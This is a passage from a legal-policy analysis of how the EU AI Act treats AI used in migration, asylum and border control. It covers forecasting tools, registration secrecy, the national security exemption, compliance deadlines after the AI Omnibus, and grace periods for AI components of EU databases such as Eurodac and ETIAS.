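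There is a reasonable case for leaving forecasting out. Point 7 concerns AI that affects particular people, and several of the Act's safeguards only work if there is someone to notify or give an explanation to. A forecast that 5,000 people may arrive next month makes no decision about any of them. Brouwer accepts that systems using open-source information to identify trends seem, at first glance, less intrusive. High-risk duties would also make forecasts for reception planning more expensive to produce.

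The case for listing forecasting tools as high-risk is that aggregate predictions can still harm individuals when governments use them to stop people from arriving, as Vavoula warns. Frontex has explored forecasting to support joint operations at the external borders. The data used for forecasting can also be intrusive. Brouwer cites the European Data Protection Supervisor's warning that social media monitoring by the EU's asylum agency raised risks to data protection and free expression for groups as well as individuals.

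Several high-risk duties could apply without an identifiable person, since a provider can test a forecast for accuracy and bias, and an authority can assess its effects on a group. Leaving forecasting off the high-risk list also matters more where the data are anonymous, because data protection law does not apply either. Vavoula gives the example of the Central Repository for Reporting and Statistics, which will compile anonymised data from the EU's migration databases. She feared that any AI in it might escape supervision until the end of 2030. If the Commission's reading of point 7(b) stands, AI that produces only aggregate statistics there would not be high-risk even after that date.

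On balance, forecasts that authorities use to plan border operations or asylum reception should be listed as high-risk in Annex III. But listing would do more to address inaccurate forecasts than harmful uses of accurate ones. A forecast could meet every technical requirement and still help a coastguard turn boats back. The authority would have to consider that risk in its impact assessment, but the prohibition on pushbacks would still have to come from refugee and human rights law. The Commission can add forecasting to the annex by delegated act if it finds that forecasting poses at least as great a risk as the uses already listed.

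## Where do migration authorities get easier rules or more time?

A migration system on the high-risk list must meet the same core duties on risk, data and accuracy as any other high-risk system. The Act's concessions to migration authorities mainly concern transparency, and most of them also apply to police.

| Subject | Ordinary rule | Rule for migration, asylum and border control |
|---|---|---|
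| Registration by public authorities | An entry in the public part of the EU database | A shorter entry in a secure section that the public cannot read |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | A summary goes into the database | No summary, even in the secure section |
| Remote biometric identification | Two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it | EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate |
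| Technical documentation | The provider gives it to the regulator on request | If an immigration or asylum authority is the provider, the documents stay on its premises |
| Reuse of personal data in a sandbox (a supervised test scheme) | A short project summary goes online | The summary may leave out sensitive operational data |

### A register that the public cannot read

The EU database is meant to help regulators and "increase the transparency towards the public", according to recital 131, which accompanies the EU AI Act's *Article 49 Registration* (2024). Providers must register their high-risk systems, and public authorities must register their use of them. Paragraph 4 of the article puts migration entries in a secure section that only the European Commission and the national authorities supervising these systems, usually data protection authorities, may read. Under the recital, each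 national authority sees only its own country's part.

That list does not include the European Data Protection Supervisor. Read literally, Article 49 bars the Supervisor from viewing the entries of the EU agencies it oversees, such as Frontex. The Supervisor can still request the information from the agencies, so the omission may be a drafting error.

The secure entries also contain little information. A provider gives its contact details and the system's name, purpose, status and countries of use. It does not have to describe how the system works or what data it uses, or supply the instructions for use. The authority using the system enters only contact details and a link to the provider's entry. Other public bodies must also add summaries of their fundamental rights and data protection impact assessments.

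Secrecy cannot explain why the summaries are missing, because the section is already closed to the public. The omission may not hamper regulators much, since authorities must separately notify them of the results of the fundamental rights assessment. But without the summaries, opening the secure section to the public would not show how an authority had assessed the risks.

Clerical tools that escape high-risk status through the filter mechanism are also listed in the secure section. For filtered systems in every field, the AI Omnibus removed two items from the entry, the provider's summary of its reasons for claiming the exemption and the list of countries. EDRi and its partners object that this will make systems harder to track across the EU. Secure migration entries never included the reasons, so they lose only the list of countries. A regulator who doubts that an asylum translation tool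 qualifies for its exemption has to ask the provider for its written assessment.

The Omnibus also now requires equality bodies and other fundamental rights authorities to obtain documents under Article 77 through the market surveillance authority, unless another law lets them ask directly. EDRi warns that this could delay scrutiny of sensitive systems, including those that migration authorities use.

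People still have a right to know when a high-risk system helps make a decision about them. Journalists and researchers can file freedom of information requests, but without a public register they may not know which systems to ask about.

### Human checks and technical documents

Article 14(5) requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before an authority acts on it. In a Verfassungsblog article, Brouwer describes this as a rule for high-risk systems in general, but it covers only those systems. It never required a second person to confirm an AI credibility score that an officer uses in an asylum case.

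Migration authorities get the waiver only if EU or national law treats the two-person check as disproportionate. Brouwer objects that the Act does not specify when the check is disproportionate or which interests lawmakers should weigh. Recital 73 refers only to the "specificities" of law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

A second check could slow a busy border crossing, but the recital keeps the burden low. The system's operator can be one of the two people, and automatically logging both confirmations may be enough. A false match could lead to a refusal of entry or detention, so a few minutes' delay seems a weak reason for a waiver. Where a waiver applies, the authority must still assign a trained person to oversee the system.

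The rule on documents in Article 78(3) applies only when a law enforcement, immigration or asylum authority is itself the provider, not when it buys a system from a company. The regulator can demand immediate access or a copy, but only staff with the right security clearance may read the documents. The rule should do little harm if data protection authorities have enough cleared staff with technical expertise.

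Article 59(1)(j) exempts only sensitive operational data from the published summary of a migration project's work in a sandbox, so the authority supervising the sandbox should still publish the rest. Brouwer, however, writes that migration projects are exempt from publishing the summary.

### Is the national security exemption a blanket exemption?

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" from the Act. The exclusion covers the whole Act, including the bans in Article 5. It applies "regardless of the type of entity", so border police forces and private contractors can benefit from it, not only intelligence services.

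Recital 24 explains what happens when purposes mix:

- If a company sells a system for both national security and border policing, the system must comply with the Act.
- If an authority takes a national security system and uses it for law enforcement or public security, even temporarily, the Act covers that use.
- If an intelligence service takes an ordinary border control system and uses it for national security, the Act does not cover that use.

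The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition called the exclusion for national security "in essence a blanket exemption", but the word "exclusively" makes it narrower than that. Point 7(b) of Annex III also contradicts the coalition's description, because it lists the assessment of a traveller's "security risk" as high-risk. Listing it would have almost no purpose if routine security screening at borders counted as national security.

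EU case law also favours a narrow reading. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), a case about the bulk retention of phone and internet data, the Court of Justice held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security. The Court described national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for example against terrorism. In *M.A.* (2022), it held that a general appeal to public order and internal security did not allow Lithuania to stop people who had entered irregularly from applying for asylum. It also held that a country may not detain asylum seekers solely because they are staying illegally, even during a declared emergency.

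These judgments do not settle how far Article 2(3) extends. *M.A.* concerned public order and internal security, which have a separate basis in the EU treaties. *La Quadrature du Net* concerned duties that governments had imposed on telecoms companies, and the Court accepted that the privacy directive did not cover interception a state carries out itself. Article 2(3), by contrast, excludes genuine national security work whoever does it.

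The coalition's concern is stronger on enforcement. An authority initially decides for itself whether its purpose is exclusively national security, and the Act does not require it to notify anyone or obtain approval. A regulator can challenge a false claim only after learning that the system exists, and an authority that considers itself exempt will not register the system. Authorities could therefore stretch the exemption beyond its legal limits without anyone noticing.

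### When do the high-risk rules start?

The AI Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules, but an authority's deadline for complying also depends on when its system first came into use. *Article 111* of the EU AI Act sets the deadlines for systems already on the market or in service.

| AI system | Compliance date |
|---|---|
| New Annex III system, from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
| Older high-risk system intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |
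| AI component of a large-scale IT system, in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 |
| Older high-risk system intended only for private users | No fixed date, unless its design changes significantly |

The Omnibus kept the August 2030 deadline but made the grace period easier to use, because recital 39 of the amending regulation applies it to a type and model of system rather than to each copy. If a company sold a visa-scoring tool to one ministry in November 2027, it could then sell identical copies to other ministries, and none of the copies would have to meet the high-risk rules until August 2030. EDRi and its partners criticise the delay for encouraging providers to put systems on the market before the deadline.

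It is less clear when registration begins. The Omnibus postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 49, on registration, is in Section 5 and has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the date in the online EU AI Act. However, Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk and contains the filter mechanism, is in Section 1, and the duty of providers and public deployers to register is in Section 3. Until those sections apply, there is no working category of high-risk systems to register.

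The law therefore probably makes registration compulsory for new systems from 2 December 2027. Migration authorities can keep older systems out of even the secure section until August 2030, unless the design of those systems changes significantly.

### The EU's shared databases

The longest grace period is for AI in the EU's large-scale IT systems. The EU AI Act's *Annex X* lists the laws behind the Schengen Information System, Eurodac and ETIAS, along with those behind:

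- the Visa Information System;
- the Entry/Exit System, which records when non-EU travellers cross the external border or are refused entry;
- ECRIS-TCN, which shows which countries hold information on a non-EU citizen's criminal convictions;
- the interoperability framework that links all these systems.

The Commission's 2021 proposal was much more lenient. Its Article 83 would have indefinitely exempted AI components introduced before a cut-off date, unless a change to the underlying EU law significantly altered their design or purpose. The final Act replaced this exemption with a deadline, so the coalition and its allies won part of what they had asked for. Lawmakers must also take the AI Act into account whenever they evaluate, replace or amend the laws in Annex X.

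The deadline does not delay the bans, so Brouwer was wrong to write that the ban on live facial recognition would apply to police use of these databases only from 2031.

The grace period appears to depend on when the AI component entered service, not on the age of the database. Article 111(1) is ambiguous, but it uses the terms "placed on the market" and "put into service", which the Act defines for AI systems. On this reading, if eu-LISA added an AI matching tool to Eurodac in 2028, the tool would have to comply from its first day, although Eurodac is over 20 years old. The coalition's claim that AI in these databases has until 2030 to comply is therefore true only of components introduced early enough.

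The AI Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 but left the cut-off at 2 August 2027, creating a four-month gap. The European Commission's draft guidelines repeat the cut-off without discussing the gap, so what follows is an inference from the wording.

A component introduced in July 2027 has until 31 December 2030 to comply. One introduced in October 2027 misses the cut-off, so it probably falls under the general rule for older public systems and must comply by 2 August 2030, five months before the July component. But the general rule excludes "the systems referred to in paragraph 1". That phrase could mean every AI component of these databases, in which case the October component would have no grace period and would have to comply from 2 December 2027.

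On either reading, the Omnibus narrowed the databases' advantage. Under the original dates, new systems elsewhere had to comply from August 2026, while a new database component could enter service up to a year later and still not have to comply until the end of 2030. The cut-off for components now comes before the high-risk rules start. Older components still get five months longer to comply than other public systems, and Article 111(1) does not end their grace period if their design changes significantly.

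### What authorities are introducing in the meantime

Not all of these databases are fully working. *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks* (Liang, 2026) reported in September that EU officials had informally allowed nine countries to postpone full biometric checks in the Entry/Exit System indefinitely. ETIAS has no start date. Euronews' *Europe delays ETIAS travel permit again* (2026) reported an indefinite delay in August, and by October Rowland's *ETIAS* (2026) called a 2026 launch unlikely. The Commission had told Which? that it would set a date "once all conditions are in place" (*European visa waiver no longer confirmed for 2026, amid EES chaos*).

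If ETIAS opens after 2 December 2027, any AI that enters service with it will have to comply immediately. ETIAS could therefore lose the grace period because of its repeated delays.

Eurodac is further ahead. According to the European Commission, new rules replaced its old regulation on 12 June 2026 and extended it from comparing fingerprints to comparing biometric data more generally. Such an expansion doesn't require AI, so the AI Act's late start matters only where authorities add AI to the database.

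New deportation powers may give migration authorities more reasons to introduce high-risk AI tools. The European Parliament approved the Return Regulation, a law on deportations, on 17 June 2026. EDRi's *What you need to know about the EU’s new digital deportation regime* (2026), written by the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition, explains that the law allows authorities to search homes, seize phones and take biometric data by force. A high-risk AI tool introduced for this work before December 2027 can run until August 2030 without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as its design does not change significantly.

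On 27 October 2026, the Commission also proposed a new regulation for Frontex. In EDRi's *EU transforms Frontex into a high-tech deportation command centre*, the coalition reports plans for a centre that would monitor social media for trends in people's movements. A related proposal would automate some steps in deportation cases, such as entering return orders in the Schengen Information System. If the proposal amends that system's legislation, lawmakers will have to take the AI Act's requirements into account.

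### A parallel legal framework?

The double-standard argument in the open letter of December 2022 concerned only the exemption for EU databases. The "parallel legal framework" that the coalition described in March 2024 covered police and security authorities as well as migration. By September 2026, the coalition was writing more broadly of a "regime of exception" in EU data protection law.

The double standard is clearest in registration. If a welfare office and a visa office each introduced a new AI system in 2028 to assess applications, both would have to meet the core high-risk duties. A benefit claimant could look up the welfare office's system and read a summary of its impact assessment, but a visa applicant could not look up the visa office's system. The difference depends on the field of use rather than nationality, but nearly everyone who applies for a visa, asylum or a residence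 permit is a foreigner.

The argument is weaker on dates. Most migration systems follow the same timetable as other public systems, which is stricter than the one for private companies. An older visa system must comply by August 2030, while an older credit-scoring system at a private bank may never have to. Recital 177 presents the 2030 deadlines as exceptional obligations that lawmakers imposed "in light of public accountability". Registration is also restricted in at least one field besides migration, since high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply, go into national registers instead of the EU database.

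When the Council, representing EU governments, announced the political deal in December 2023, it cited the confidentiality of sensitive operational data and the need to preserve law enforcement's ability to use AI as reasons for the exceptions. Secrecy is a reasonable concern for some tools, because smugglers who knew which travel patterns a system flagged could advise people to avoid them. But a public entry could name the system, its supplier and its purpose without revealing the patterns. The secrecy rule also covers every listed migration use, including filtered tools that only translate interviews or sort files, where there is little for anyone to evade.

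Recital 24 bases the national security exclusion on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. This explains why the Act excludes intelligence work, but it does not justify special treatment for ordinary migration control, on which the EU has legislated extensively.

The coalition blamed lobbying for these exceptions. In January 2025, Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists, reported from internal records of the Council negotiations that France had led the governments pressing for a broad national security exemption. The records support the coalition's account of where that exemption came from, although lobbying does not show that the official reasons are wrong.

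Lawmakers said the later dates were needed to allow time to adapt. The EU's amending regulation cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national regulators. EDRi and its partners reply that the EU should have provided guidance and resources instead of postponing safeguards. The official argument is strongest for technical requirements such as accuracy and robustness, because providers need to know how to test for them. It is much weaker for the duty to tell people that an authority is using AI on them, which needs no technical standard and could have started earlier.
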